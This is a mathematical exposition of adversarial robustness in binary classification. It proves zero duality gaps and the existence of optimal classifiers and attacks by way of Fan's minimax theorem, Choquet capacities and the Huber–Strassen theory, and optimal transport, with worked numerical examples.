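*Mixed Nash Equilibria* motivates randomisation with an example on the line. The budget is 1, class 0 sits at 0, and class 1 is split equally between −1 and 1. One classifier assigns label 1 below −1/2 and another assigns it above 1/2. Each has an adversarial risk of 1, but a fair coin toss between them has a risk of 3/4. The coin toss corresponds to f = 1/2 outside [−1/2, 1/2] and f = 0 inside. For t below 1/2 the level set is everything outside the interval, with risk 1, and for larger t it is empty,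 with risk 1/2. The average is 3/4, so always answering 0, which has risk 1/2, is better than tossing the coin. It is also optimal, because the adversary can make the classes identical by splitting both equally between −1/2 and 1/2.

### A proof that the gap is zero

We can now assemble a proof from these standard ingredients. Let C be the set of continuous functions from Euclidean space to [0, 1].

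**Fan's theorem for continuous classifiers.** The set C is convex and the payoff is linear in f and in the attack. For each f in C, the payoff is also continuous in the attack, by the definition of weak convergence. K is convex and compact, and it is Hausdorff because weak convergence comes from a metric. All of Fan's hypotheses hold, so

inf over f in C of R(f) = max over (q0, q1) in K of [ inf over f in C of r(f, q0, q1) ].

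Suppose the adversary moves first and chooses an attack (q0, q1). By Lusin's theorem, for any Borel region A and any positive delta, some function in C equals the indicator of A except on a set where q0 and q1 together have mass below delta. The payoffs of this function and A differ by at most delta, so continuous functions do at least as well as regions. They do no better, because the level-set identity with zero budget shows that the payoff of f is the average of the payoffs of its level sets, so some level set does at least as well as f. The inner infimum is therefore the Bayes error of (q0, q1), and the right-hand side equals L.

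**The classifier moves first.** For each f in C, some level set has an adversarial risk of at most R(f), so U is at most the left-hand side, and hence U ≤ L. Weak duality gives L ≤ U, so the gap is zero.

We can use Lusin's theorem only after the adversary has committed to an attack. The theorem changes the classifier on a set that is negligible under that attack, but another attack could move all the data into that set. To go from continuous functions to regions, we use thresholding, which controls the risk under every attack. The resulting regions are open, so their risks raise no measurability problems.

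The proof also shows that an optimal attack exists. It expresses the Bayes error as an infimum of continuous functions of the attack, so the Bayes error is upper semicontinuous and attains its maximum on the compact set K. The error need not be continuous, because it can jump up in a limit, though never down. For example, if class 0 sits at 1/n and class 1 at 0, with equal weights, the error is 0 for every n but 1/2 in the limit.

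Several published proofs come close to this one. *Mixed Nash Equilibria* proves a zero gap for random mixtures of classifiers under a bounded, upper semicontinuous loss, and notes that the adversary's guarantee is the same against plain classifiers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues provide the missing step from mixtures back to single regions. Frank and Niles-Weed also replace regions by functions, but they work with training losses and use Fenchel–Rockafellar duality, a general theorem of convex optimisation.

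### Perimeter, total variation and the optimal region

The proof does not produce an optimal region. In the example of the bell curves, ever steeper ramps through 0 have risks that approach 0.309 without reaching it, and their limit, the threshold at 0, is not continuous. Bungert and colleagues use the level-set identity in a different way to obtain an optimal region, for an adversary who moves each input by strictly less than epsilon. They start by splitting the adversarial risk into two parts,

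R(A) = clean error of A + epsilon · Per(A),

where epsilon · Per(A) is the weighted probability of the inputs that the classifier labels correctly but the adversary can push across the boundary. Bungert and colleagues call Per a nonlocal perimeter, because for small epsilon and smooth data it behaves like the length or area of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data there.

For a function f, the corresponding quantity is a total variation:

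TV(f) = (1/epsilon) · ( w0 E_p0[f^ − f] + w1 E_p1[f − f_] ).

The total variation TV(f) measures how much f varies within the adversary's reach, and it equals the average perimeter of the level sets of f, a relation called a coarea formula. Minimising the clean error plus epsilon · TV(f) is a convex problem with the same minimum as the original problem. Researchers in image processing have long used problems of this form to remove noise while keeping edges sharp.

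To find an optimal region, Bungert and colleagues take regions whose risks approach U. The indicators of these regions have a subsequence that converges in a weak sense to some function u with values in [0, 1]. The limit need not be an indicator, since the indicators of ever finer stripes of equal width converge to the constant 1/2. But the risk of u, computed for the weaker adversary who cannot exploit negligible sets, is at most U. By the level-set identity, almost every level set of u is then optimal against that adversary. Adjusting one of these level sets on a negligible set makes it optimal against the original adversary as well.

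The adjustment requires a reference measure that covers everything within the adversary's reach and is regular enough at small scales. Such a measure exists if the data have densities or consist of finitely many points. The adjustment also relies on the strict limit on movement. For the closed balls used in the proof above, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim's existence theorem gives an optimal Borel region, which forms a pure equilibrium with the optimal attack.

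### When mixing classifiers does help

These results concern a classifier that may use any region. In practice a designer has a limited family, such as linear classifiers or networks of a given size, and a mixture may then beat every member. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure the benefit by a "matching penny gap". For each labelled input, take the share of the mixture that the adversary can fool with a separate move for each classifier, and subtract the largest share that a single move can fool. They prove that

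risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − expected matching penny gap.

In the coin-toss example above, the adversary can fool either classifier on the class-0 input at 0, but the two classifiers require opposite moves. The gap there is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and it is zero for class 1. Since class 0 has weight 1/2, the risk of the mixture is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, as before. Mixing helps only if the expected gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the lowest risk in the family. Adding a classifier much weaker than the rest is therefore seldom useful, unless it fails in very different places.

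Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also give an example in the plane with a budget of 1. Class 1 has weight 1/2 at (0, 1), and class 0 has weight 1/6 at each of (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2). The lowest adversarial risk that a single linear classifier can achieve is 1/3. Two linear classifiers whose boundaries slope in opposite directions both achieve it, and an even mixture of them has a risk of 1/4.

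Thresholding this mixture gives two regions, the union and the intersection of the two half-planes labelled 1. The union contains a point within reach of each of the three class-0 inputs, so its risk is 1/2. The intersection is a wedge that contains every point within reach of (0, 1) and none within reach of the class-0 inputs, so its risk is 0, far below that of the mixture. Randomisation helped only because the family contained half-planes but no wedges.

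Every level set of a finite mixture is a union of intersections of the decision regions of the classifiers being mixed. If a family of classifiers is closed under unions and intersections, it already contains these sets, so Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that finite mixtures cannot improve on its members. Thresholding a classifier that adds random noise to its input gives a version of randomised smoothing, which outputs the label most likely under noise. In this version, the cut-off need not be 1/2.

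If two regions are each optimal among all regions, a mixture of them cannot have a risk below U, so by the formula its expected matching penny gap must be zero. Therefore, for almost every input, if the adversary can fool each region separately, a single move fools both.

With three or more classes, a single threshold can't turn a vector of label probabilities into a label, and randomisation can lower the optimal risk. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) study this case using graph theory in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*.

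## The proof by Choquet capacities

Fan's theorem gives a zero duality gap and an optimal attack, but no optimal region. Pydi and Jog obtain all three by treating the probability of an expansion as a capacity, a set function that resembles a probability but need not be additive, and applying a theorem from robust statistics. That theorem also yields a single attack that is optimal for all class weights.

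### Testing one set of distributions against another

In the simplest testing problem, an observation comes from one of two known distributions, p0 or p1. A test is a region A, and the statistician chooses p1 when the observation falls in A. The probability of a false alarm is p0(A), and the probability of a miss is p1(A^c). By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best tests compare the likelihood ratio, the density of p1 divided by that of p0, with a threshold. Another test can have fewer misses than one of these only if it has more false alarms.

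Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, considered a statistician who knows each distribution only approximately. A set P0 of distributions takes the place of p0, and a set P1 takes the place of p1. The statistician wants a guarantee that holds for every member of both sets, so what matters is the upper probability

v0(A) = sup over q in P0 of q(A),

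and v1, defined in the same way from P1. A test A then has a false-alarm probability of at most v0(A) and a miss probability of at most v1(A^c).

The classification game is a case of this problem. If P0 and P1 are the infinity-Wasserstein balls around p0 and p1, the expansion identity gives v0(A) = p0(A^epsilon) and v1(A^c) = p1((A^c)^epsilon), so

R(A) = w0 v0(A) + w1 v1(A^c).

Huber and Strassen's theorem requires v0 and v1 to be capacities, which Choquet introduced in the 1950s. A function v on the Borel sets is a capacity if it satisfies four axioms:

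1. v(empty set) = 0 and v(whole space) = 1.
2. If A is contained in B, then v(A) ≤ v(B).
3. If sets A_n grow to A, then v(A_n) rises to v(A).
4. If closed sets F_n shrink to F, then v(F_n) falls to v(F).

It must also be 2-alternating, meaning that

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B) for all A and B.

For a probability distribution, the two sides are equal. In general, the inequality expresses diminishing returns. Rearranged as v(A ∪ B) − v(B) ≤ v(A) − v(A ∩ B), it means that adding A \ B to B raises v by no more than adding it to the subset A ∩ B.

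Now suppose that v0 and v1 are 2-alternating capacities, and that P0 consists of all distributions q with q(A) ≤ v0(A) for every A, and P1 likewise for v1. Then there are a q0 in P0 and a q1 in P1, with likelihood ratio π, such that for every threshold t

q0(π > t) = v0(π > t) and q1(π ≤ t) = v1(π ≤ t).

The distributions q0 and q1 are called a least favourable pair. If the statistician chooses class 1 whenever π exceeds t, no member of P0 causes more false alarms than q0, and no member of P1 causes more misses than q1. A likelihood-ratio test between q0 and q1 is therefore a minimax test between P0 and P1.

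### One pair for every class weight

The threshold t corresponds to the ratio of the class weights. Let t = w0/w1 and divide the adversarial risk by w1, which gives t v0(A) + v1(A^c). Let A_t be the region where π > t. For every region B,

t v0(A_t) + v1(A_t^c) = t q0(A_t) + q1(A_t^c) ≤ t q0(B) + q1(B^c) ≤ t v0(B) + v1(B^c).

The equality is the property of the least favourable pair. The first inequality holds because A_t gives each point the label with the larger weighted density under q0 and q1, and the second because q0 and q1 lie below v0 and v1. Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that A_t has the smallest adversarial risk. The middle shows that the Bayes error of (q0, q1) equals this risk, so the pair is an optimal attack. Changing the weights changes t and the region A_t but not the pair, so the adversary does not need to know how common each class is. Because the pair is hardest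 to tell apart at every weight, it is also hardest under a wide range of training losses.

In the example of the bell curves with means −1 and 1 and a budget of 0.5, the least favourable pair is N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.5, 1), with π(x) = e^x. If class 0 makes up three quarters of the data, then t = 3 and the optimal region is everything above ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Its adversarial risk is 0.223, which is also the Bayes error of the shifted pair. With equal weights the boundary moves to 0, but the optimal attack stays the same.

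Without the 2-alternating condition, the hardest pair can depend on the weights. Suppose there are four possible inputs and class 1 has probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0). For class 0 the adversary may choose a = (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2), b = (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0), or any mixture of them. The upper probability v0 is then the larger of a(A) and b(A), and

v0({1, 2, 3}) + v0({1}) = 1 + 1/2, while v0({1, 2}) + v0({1, 3}) = 1/2 + 1/2.

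So v0 is not 2-alternating. The Bayes errors are as follows.

| Class-0 distribution | Equal weights | Class 0 has weight 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| b | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Even mixture of a and b | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The adversary's only optimal choice is the even mixture when the classes have equal weights and b when class 0 has weight 1/3, so no single distribution is optimal in both cases.

Huber and Strassen also show that their condition is necessary in a certain sense. Bednarski (1982) gives a related converse, that if such least informative pairs exist, a 2-alternating capacity generates the set of distributions. *The necessity of strongly subadditive capacities for Neyman-Pearson minimax tests* (1988) proves another converse for weakly compact sets ("strongly subadditive" is another name for the 2-alternating inequality). Augustin extends the testing theory to more general interval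 probabilities, which need not satisfy the inequality.

### Expansions define a 2-alternating capacity

Let p be a distribution on Euclidean space, and let v(A) = p(A^epsilon) for every Borel set A. Pydi and Jog's key lemma is that v is a 2-alternating capacity. The first two axioms follow immediately because the expansion of the empty set is empty, the expansion of the whole space is the whole space, and the expansion of a set contains the expansion of each of its subsets.

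The third axiom holds because expansion commutes with unions. A point is within epsilon of the union of the A_n exactly when it is within epsilon of at least one of them. So if the A_n grow to A, their expansions grow to A^epsilon, and the probabilities converge because p is a probability distribution.

Expansion does not commute with intersections. A point within epsilon of A ∩ B is within epsilon of both sets, so

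(A ∩ B)^epsilon is contained in A^epsilon ∩ B^epsilon.

But a point can be close to both sets without being close to any point they share. Combining this inclusion with the rule for unions gives

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ p(A^epsilon ∪ B^epsilon) + p(A^epsilon ∩ B^epsilon) = v(A) + v(B),

which is the 2-alternating inequality. It is strict if p puts all its mass at 0 on the line and A and B are the single points epsilon and −epsilon. The left side is then 1 + 0 and the right side is 1 + 1.

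We can also read v(A) as the probability that a ball of radius epsilon around a random input meets A. Such probabilities satisfy a series of inequalities that Choquet defined, one for each number of sets, but the minimax theorem needs only the one for two sets.

For the fourth axiom, let closed sets F_n shrink to F, and suppose that x lies in the expansion of every F_n. Then each F_n contains a point x_n within epsilon of x. These points lie in the closed ball of radius epsilon around x, which is compact in Euclidean space, so some subsequence converges to a point x* of the ball. For every m, the sequence stays inside the closed set F_m from the mth term onwards, so x* belongs to F_m. Therefore x* belongs to F, and x lies in F^epsilon. The expansions of the F_n thus shrink to F^epsilon, and their probabilities fall to v(F).

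This works only if the sets are closed. The intervals (0, 1/n) shrink to the empty set, but the expansion of each contains 0, so if p puts all its mass at 0, v stays at 1. The adversary's balls must be closed too, as in the proof that the set of attacks is compact.

### From the capacities to an equilibrium

Pydi and Jog's minimax theorem for Euclidean space now follows in a few steps.

**The permitted attacks are exactly the distributions below v, as Huber and Strassen's theorem requires.** By the expansion identity, every q in the infinity-Wasserstein ball around p satisfies q(B) ≤ p(B^epsilon) for every B. Conversely, by a theorem of Strassen, any q that satisfies all these inequalities can be reached from p without moving mass farther than epsilon, so it lies in the ball. Huber and Strassen's Lemma 2.5 also provides, for any A, a distribution q below v with q(A) = v(A). Pydi and Jog use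 this lemma to prove the expansion identity again without constructing a map.

Applying Huber and Strassen's Lemma 3.1 to v0 and v1 gives a region A* that minimises w0 v0(A) + w1 v1(A^c). This sum is the adversarial risk R(A), so R(A*) = U.

**The optimal attack.** Huber and Strassen's Theorem 4.1 gives a pair (q0, q1) in the two balls whose Bayes error equals U.

This pair shows that L is at least U, so by weak duality the gap is zero, and A* and (q0, q1) form a pure equilibrium.

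### A direct proof that one attack serves every weight

For adversaries who move inputs, we can also derive the universal attack from Fan's theorem. Take finitely many weight ratios t1 < ... < tk. The classifier chooses a continuous function f_j with values in [0, 1] for each ratio, but the adversary must use the same attack for all of them. The payoff is

Σ_j ( t_j E_q0[f_j] + E_q1[1 − f_j] ).

The payoff of the combined game is linear in the functions and in the attack, so Fan's theorem applies as before. The game therefore has a value, and the adversary has an optimal attack.

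Suppose the classifier moves first, and let s = f_1 + ... + f_k. The classifier can redistribute this total at each point, filling the terms with the smallest ratios t_j first, so that g_1 is the part of s up to 1, g_2 is the part between 1 and 2, and so on. This cannot hurt the classifier, because the class-1 loss k − s stays the same and the class-0 loss Σ_j t_j g_j is at most Σ_j t_j f_j. Every g_j now rises with s, so moving a class-0 input to where s is highest maximises all the g_j at once, and moving a class-1 input to where s is lowest minimises them all. A single attack therefore does as much damage as k attacks designed separately.

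Let m(t) be the smallest possible adversarial risk at ratio t, divided by w1. The classifier's total loss is at least m(t1) + ... + m(tk), so the Bayes errors of the adversary's optimal attack, also divided by w1, add up to at least this sum. By weak duality, the scaled error at each ratio t_j is at most m(t_j), so the two must be equal. The attack is therefore optimal at all k ratios.

The Bayes error is upper semicontinuous in the attack, so the optimal attacks at a given ratio form a closed subset of the compact set K of permitted attacks. We have just shown that any finite number of these subsets have an attack in common. Since K is compact, all of them have an attack in common, and that attack is optimal at every ratio.

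### An adversarial Bayes classifier exists

An adversarial Bayes classifier is a region with the smallest possible adversarial risk. We can prove that one exists by constructing it from a sequence of near-optimal regions, without citing Huber and Strassen's lemma.

The 2-alternating inequality carries over from v0 and v1 to the risk. The complement of A ∪ B is the intersection of the complements, and the complement of A ∩ B is their union. Applying the inequality to v0 with A and B, and to v1 with their complements, gives

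R(A ∪ B) + R(A ∩ B) ≤ R(A) + R(B).

Let e(A) = R(A) − U be the excess risk of A, which is never negative. Subtracting 2U from both sides and dropping e(A ∪ B) leaves

e(A ∩ B) ≤ e(A) + e(B).

So the intersection of two near-optimal regions is nearly optimal too. Choose Borel regions A_1, A_2, ... with e(A_n) ≤ 2^(−n). By repeating the last inequality, we get

e(A_m ∩ ... ∩ A_n) ≤ 2^(−m) + ... + 2^(−n) < 2^(1−m).

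As n grows with m fixed, the finite intersections shrink to B_m, the set of points that belong to every A_k with k ≥ m. By the second axiom, v0(B_m) is at most v0 of each finite intersection. The complements of the intersections grow to B_m^c, so by the third axiom their v1 values rise to v1(B_m^c). Hence e(B_m) ≤ 2^(1−m).

Finally let m grow. The sets B_m grow to

A* = the set of points that belong to all but finitely many of the A_n,

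which is a Borel set. By the third axiom v0(B_m) rises to v0(A*), and by the second v1((A*)^c) ≤ v1(B_m^c) for every m. So e(A*) is at most the limit of e(B_m), which is 0, and A* is optimal.

The excess risks must have a finite sum. For example, suppose there is no adversary, p0 is uniform on [0, 1], and p1 is uniform on [2, 3]. Let each A_n be [2, 3] with a hole in it. The first two holes have length 1/2 and together cover the interval, the next three have length 1/3 and cover it again, and so on. The excess risk tends to 0, but every point of [2, 3] falls into infinitely many holes. A* is then empty and has a risk of 1/2, although the optimal risk is 0. Passing to a subsequence avoids this, because any sequence of excess risks that tends to 0 has a subsequence with a finite sum.

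The inequality for R also shows that if two regions are optimal, so are their union and intersection. The four-point example violates this. With equal weights, the regions {1, 2} and {1, 3} both achieve the optimal worst-case risk of 3/8, but their union {1, 2, 3} and intersection {1} both have risk 1/2.

The proof uses only the second and third axioms and the 2-alternating inequality. It doesn't use the fourth axiom, the only one whose proof required compact balls, so an adversarial Bayes classifier exists in every complete separable metric space and for every pair of distributions. The argument also works if the adversary must move each input by strictly less than epsilon, since open expansions behave the same way under unions and intersections. More generally, each input can have any set of permitted destinations, such as the small rotations of an image. If we define v(A) as the probability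 that an input has a permitted destination in A, the same proof applies as long as these probabilities are well defined.

Other existence proofs need more structure. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri's 2021 paper covered Euclidean space but excluded some norms whose balls have flat faces. Their extended version covers all norms and corrects an error in the original about the measurability of expansions in general metric spaces. The capacity proof does not use the shape of the balls, and it expands only Borel sets, so it does not need expansions of universally measurable sets to be universally measurable.

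The capacity proof works directly with intersections and unions of the regions, so it also does not need the weak limit or the reference measure that Bungert and colleagues use. Both approaches still depend on the 2-alternating inequality. The total variation that Bungert and colleagues minimise is convex because the perimeter satisfies this inequality.

### Which distributions the theorem covers

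Published statements of the Euclidean theorem differ in their hypotheses. In the 2021 conference version, Pydi and Jog state it for arbitrary distributions and all Lebesgue measurable regions. They also incorrectly equate the Lebesgue measurable sets with the completed Borel sets. They dropped this remark from the January 2022 version but kept the theorem's hypotheses. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, subtitled *An Expanded Study*, they say they prove that a pure equilibrium exists and mention no condition on the distributions. Frank and Niles-Weed restate the theorem only for distributions with densities.

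The conflict comes from the choice of regions. When the distributions lack densities, the adversarial risk of some Lebesgue measurable regions is undefined, so the theorem cannot hold literally for arbitrary distributions and all such regions. If the classifier may use only Borel regions, every step of the capacity proof works for arbitrary distributions, because the proofs of the axioms and the 2-alternating inequality don't use densities.

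Assuming densities makes R(A) well defined for Lebesgue measurable regions, but the payoff r(A, p0', p1') can still be undefined. The adversary can move a class that has a density onto a set of zero volume, for example by pushing all inputs near a plane onto that plane. A Lebesgue measurable region may then have no well-defined probability under the perturbed distribution. Borel regions avoid this problem too.

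When the classes have densities, excluding the other regions does not raise the lowest error the classifier can achieve. Let A be any Lebesgue measurable region, and add its boundary points to get its closure. The expansion of the closure differs from the expansion of A only in points at distance exactly epsilon from A. These points have zero volume, so the class-0 error does not change. The complement gains no points, so the class-1 error cannot rise. So for every region, some closed, and hence Borel, region is at least as good. In particular, some adversarial Bayes classifier is closed in this case.

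### What fails in infinite dimensions

Pydi and Jog explain that the capacity proof does not extend to general complete separable metric spaces because A^epsilon is not always measurable when A is universally measurable. Restricting the classifier to Borel regions removes this obstacle, but the fourth axiom can still fail.

In the space of square-summable sequences, let e_n be the sequence with 1 in the nth place and 0 elsewhere. Any two of these points are at distance √2, so the set F_n = {e_n, e_(n+1), ...} is closed. As n grows, the sets F_n shrink to the empty set. Every e_n is at distance 1 from the origin, so if p puts all its mass at the origin and the budget is 1, then v(F_n) = 1 for every n, whereas v(empty set) = 0.

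Buja (1986), in *On the Huber-Strassen Theorem*, notes that the fourth axiom is equivalent to weak compactness of the set of distributions. Here the adversary can place all the mass at e_n for any n, and as n grows these attacks do not converge to any distribution. The capacity proof fails for the same reason as the proof by Fan's theorem. Both proofs work in any complete separable space whose closed balls are compact, including finite spaces such as the set of digital images of a given size.

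The existence of an adversarial Bayes classifier does not depend on the fourth axiom, so it also holds in infinite dimensions. This provides the optimal region that Pydi and Jog's results, proved by optimal transport for more general spaces, do not guarantee. For equal weights, their results give a zero duality gap and an optimal attack in every complete separable normed space. This attack and the region constructed above form a pure equilibrium.

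### Contamination, total variation and Prokhorov neighbourhoods

Huber and Strassen designed their theory for adversaries who corrupt part of the data. Let eta be the corrupted share in Huber's contamination model. In a total variation neighbourhood of radius delta, the adversary can move a share delta of the mass anywhere. In a Prokhorov neighbourhood, the adversary can also move the rest of the mass by at most epsilon. The largest probability each adversary can give a non-empty set A is as follows.

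| Neighbourhood of p | Largest probability of A | Fourth axiom in Euclidean space |
|---|---|---|
| Every input moves at most epsilon | p(A^epsilon) | Holds |
| Contamination | (1 − eta) p(A) + eta | Fails |
| Total variation | the smaller of 1 and p(A) + delta | Fails |
| Prokhorov | the smaller of 1 and p(A^epsilon) + delta | Fails |

All four functions satisfy the first three axioms and the 2-alternating inequality. The last three do so because each has the form f(v(A)), where v is 2-alternating and f is increasing and concave. The concavity of f preserves the diminishing returns of v. Adversarial Bayes classifiers therefore exist for all four neighbourhoods.

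The fourth axiom fails in the last three cases because the adversary can send mass arbitrarily far away. The half-lines [n, ∞) shrink to the empty set, but a total variation adversary can put a share delta of the mass in any one of them. This cannot happen in a compact space, where closed sets that shrink to the empty set are eventually empty. Buja points out that the Huber-Strassen theorem, as originally stated, does not cover contamination and total variation outside compact spaces, although Huber and Strassen say that all the customary neighbourhoods satisfy their condition.

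Buja repairs this by changing which sets count as closed. For the contamination and total variation functions, if Borel sets A_n shrink to a non-empty set A, the values for A_n fall to the value for A, even if the sets are not closed. This is because the adversary can place the corrupted mass in any set with at least one point. By a theorem of Kuratowski, every complete separable metric space can be given a compact topology with the same Borel sets. In that topology the fourth axiom holds, and the Huber-Strassen theorem applies. The least favourable pair and the optimal tests remain valid in the original space because they depend only on the Borel sets.

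This repair does not work for adversaries who move inputs. Suppose p puts all its mass at 0, the budget is 1, and A_n consists of the interval (0, 1/n) and the point 10. These sets shrink to the point 10. The adversary can move the mass into every A_n, so p(A_n^epsilon) = 1, but it cannot move the mass to 10. The original topology is therefore needed when the adversary can move every input, and in Euclidean space it already gives the fourth axiom.

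Prokhorov neighbourhoods also allow small movements, which cause the same difficulty, so Buja's method does not cover them either. But if the inputs lie in a compact set, such as the cube of possible pixel intensities, the fourth axiom holds without any repair. Pydi and Jog suggest that the link with capacities could extend their results to total variation and Prokhorov neighbourhoods. On a compact input space, the Huber-Strassen theorem gives a pure equilibrium for both.

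## The proof by optimal transport

The capacity proof shows that an equilibrium exists but gives no formula for the value. Optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently, provides one.

Suppose a class-0 input x0 and a class-1 input x1 are at most 2 epsilon apart. Their midpoint is within epsilon of both, so the adversary can move either input there. Whichever label the classifier gives the midpoint, it is wrong for one of the two inputs. Bhagoji and colleagues call such inputs adversarially indistinguishable. Any pairing of class-0 mass with nearby class-1 mass therefore gives a lower bound on every classifier's error. The theorem is that the best of these bounds equals the value of the game.

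### The transport cost D

A coupling of p0 and p1 is a joint distribution of two inputs x0 and x1, the first distributed as p0 and the second as p1. It describes one way of pairing the two classes. Define

D(p0, p1) = min over couplings of P(|x0 − x1| > 2 epsilon).

D is the smallest probability that any coupling of the two classes gives to pairs more than 2 epsilon apart, so 1 − D is the largest share of the two classes that we can match within 2 epsilon. Some coupling attains this minimum, because the couplings of two fixed distributions form a weakly compact set and the pairs more than 2 epsilon apart form an open set, whose probability cannot jump up in a weak limit.

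When the budget is zero, D is the total variation distance. For a positive budget, it is not a distance. Pydi and Jog give the example of three point masses at 0, 2 epsilon and 4 epsilon, where D is 0 between neighboring masses but 1 between the first and third. They also show that D is 0 exactly when the infinity-Wasserstein distance between the classes is at most 2 epsilon.

To show that a coupling is optimal, we need a bound from the other side. Let C be a closed set, and write C^(2 epsilon) for the points at distance at most 2 epsilon from C. If x1 lies in C, then either x0 lies in C^(2 epsilon) or the two inputs are more than 2 epsilon apart. Hence for every coupling

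p1(C) ≤ p0(C^(2 epsilon)) + P(|x0 − x1| > 2 epsilon).

Strassen's theorem is that the best bound of this kind is exact:

D(p0, p1) = sup over closed C of [ p1(C) − p0(C^(2 epsilon)) ].

Strassen's theorem holds in every complete separable metric space. In *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*, Strassen (1965) also obtained a new definition of the Prokhorov distance, which allows small movements of all the mass together with arbitrary movements of a small part. The capacity proof already used the case D = 0, with epsilon in place of 2 epsilon, to show that every distribution below the capacity lies in the infinity-Wasserstein ball.

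### The value for equal weights

For equal weights, the value of the game is

(1 − D(p0, p1)) / 2.

Bhagoji and colleagues proved in 2019 that this is the lowest adversarial risk of any measurable classifier. Later that year Pydi and Jog used Strassen's theorem to give a shorter proof for closed decision regions. We can shorten the argument further, and also prove that the duality gap is zero, by including the adversary's side of the game.

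**A good region.** Take a closed set C and let A be the set of points at distance at most epsilon from C. A class-1 input in C is safe, because every point within its reach lies in A. The adversary can make the classifier err on a class-0 input only if the input is within epsilon of some point of A, and then it lies in C^(2 epsilon). So

R(A) ≤ (1/2) [ p0(C^(2 epsilon)) + 1 − p1(C) ].

By Strassen's theorem, we can choose C so that the right-hand side is as close as we like to (1 − D)/2. Hence U ≤ (1 − D)/2.

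The adversary can build a good attack from an optimal coupling. Whenever x0 and x1 are within 2 epsilon of each other, the adversary moves both to their midpoint, and it leaves all other inputs unchanged. No input moves farther than epsilon. In a share 1 − D of the pairs, the two inputs are now at the same point, so any classifier errs on one of them. Its error is therefore at least (1 − D)/2, which gives L ≥ (1 − D)/2.

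Weak duality gives L ≤ U, so both equal (1 − D)/2 and the midpoint attack is optimal.

Pydi and Jog (2022) describe the same result geometrically. D is the smallest total variation distance between a distribution in the ball around p0 and one in the ball around p1, and they use the midpoint attack to show that this minimum is attained. For the two bell curves whose game has value 0.309, D is 0.383, which is also the total variation distance between the shifted curves.

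The formula makes the value easy to compute in some cases. Suppose class 0 is uniform on [0, 1] and all of class 1 is at 0. If the budget epsilon is at most 1/2, the part of class 0 that can be matched with class 1 is [0, 2 epsilon], so D = 1 − 2 epsilon and the value is epsilon. For larger budgets, the value stays at 1/2.

Pydi and Jog use these distributions to compare the adversary with a stronger one, who must keep only the average movement within the budget. They set the budget to epsilon = 3/4 and give the value against the weaker adversary as 3/8. But every class-0 input is within 1 of 0, so their formula gives 1/2, the same as for the stronger adversary. The values do differ when the budget is 1/4. The value against the weaker adversary, who must keep every movement within the budget, is then 1/4. The stronger adversary can halve every class-0 coordinate and spread class 1 evenly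 over [0, 1/2]. This moves each class by 1/4 on average and makes the two classes identical, so the error rises to 1/2.

Ordinary Wasserstein distances also bound the value, through Markov's inequality. If W is the smallest average distance between x0 and x1 over all couplings, then D ≤ W/(2 epsilon), so the value is at least (1 − W/(2 epsilon))/2. Such bounds are often loose. In the example with a budget of 1/4, W is 1/2 and the bound is 0, although the value is 1/4.

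### A finite example

Let epsilon = 1, so that inputs up to 2 apart can be matched, and let the classes have equal weights. Class 0 has mass 0.5 at 0 and 0.5 at 3. Class 1 has mass 0.7 at 1.5 and 0.3 at 10.

The class-1 mass at 1.5 is within 2 of both class-0 points, but the mass at 10 is too far from either. The class-0 points have a total mass of 1, so we can match all of the 0.7 at 1.5 and nothing more. Hence D = 0.3, and the value is 0.35.

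The classifier can guarantee this value by assigning label 1 on [9, 11] and label 0 everywhere else. The adversary then cannot cause an error on class 0 or on the class-1 input at 10. The classifier misclassifies only the class-1 input at 1.5, so its error is 0.7/2 = 0.35.

For the attack, one optimal coupling matches half the mass at 1.5 with class-0 mass at 0 and the other half with class-0 mass at 3. The midpoints are 0.75 and 2.25, and the perturbed distributions are as follows.

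| Location | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.3 |

A classifier that knows these distributions still misclassifies 0.35 of one class or the other at each of the two midpoints. With equal weights, its error is (0.35 + 0.35)/2 = 0.35. The adversary could also split the mass at 1.5 unevenly, as long as neither part exceeds the 0.5 available on its side.

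This attack sends identical inputs of the same class to different places, which a transport map cannot do. Suppose the adversary moves first and may use only maps. It can send the class-0 point at 0 anywhere in [−1, 1] and the one at 3 anywhere in [2, 4]. These intervals do not overlap, and the class-1 mass at 1.5 must all move to a single place, so it can meet at most one of the class-0 points. The two class distributions then overlap by at most 0.5, so the adversary can guarantee only 0.25.

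When the classifier moves first, maps are as good as any other attack against a fixed region, so the best guarantee is still 0.35. The game restricted to maps therefore has a duality gap of 0.10. The gap disappears if the adversary tosses a fair coin to decide whether to send the mass at 1.5 to 0.75 or to 2.25. The classifier knows the probabilities but not the outcome, so it faces the distributions in the table.

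The gap depends on the mass being concentrated at a single point. If we spread the mass of 0.7 evenly over the interval from 1.4 to 1.6, a map can send the left half to 0.75 and the right half to 2.25, and the adversary can again guarantee 0.35.

### Matchings and vertex covers

For finite distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues note that the formula is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory. The graph has a vertex for every input, with the class-0 inputs on one side and the class-1 inputs on the other. An edge joins two inputs of different classes if they are at most 2 epsilon apart. A matching is a set of edges that share no vertices, and a vertex cover is a set of vertices that contains at least one end of every edge. By the theorem, the largest matching has as many edges as the smallest vertex cover has vertices.

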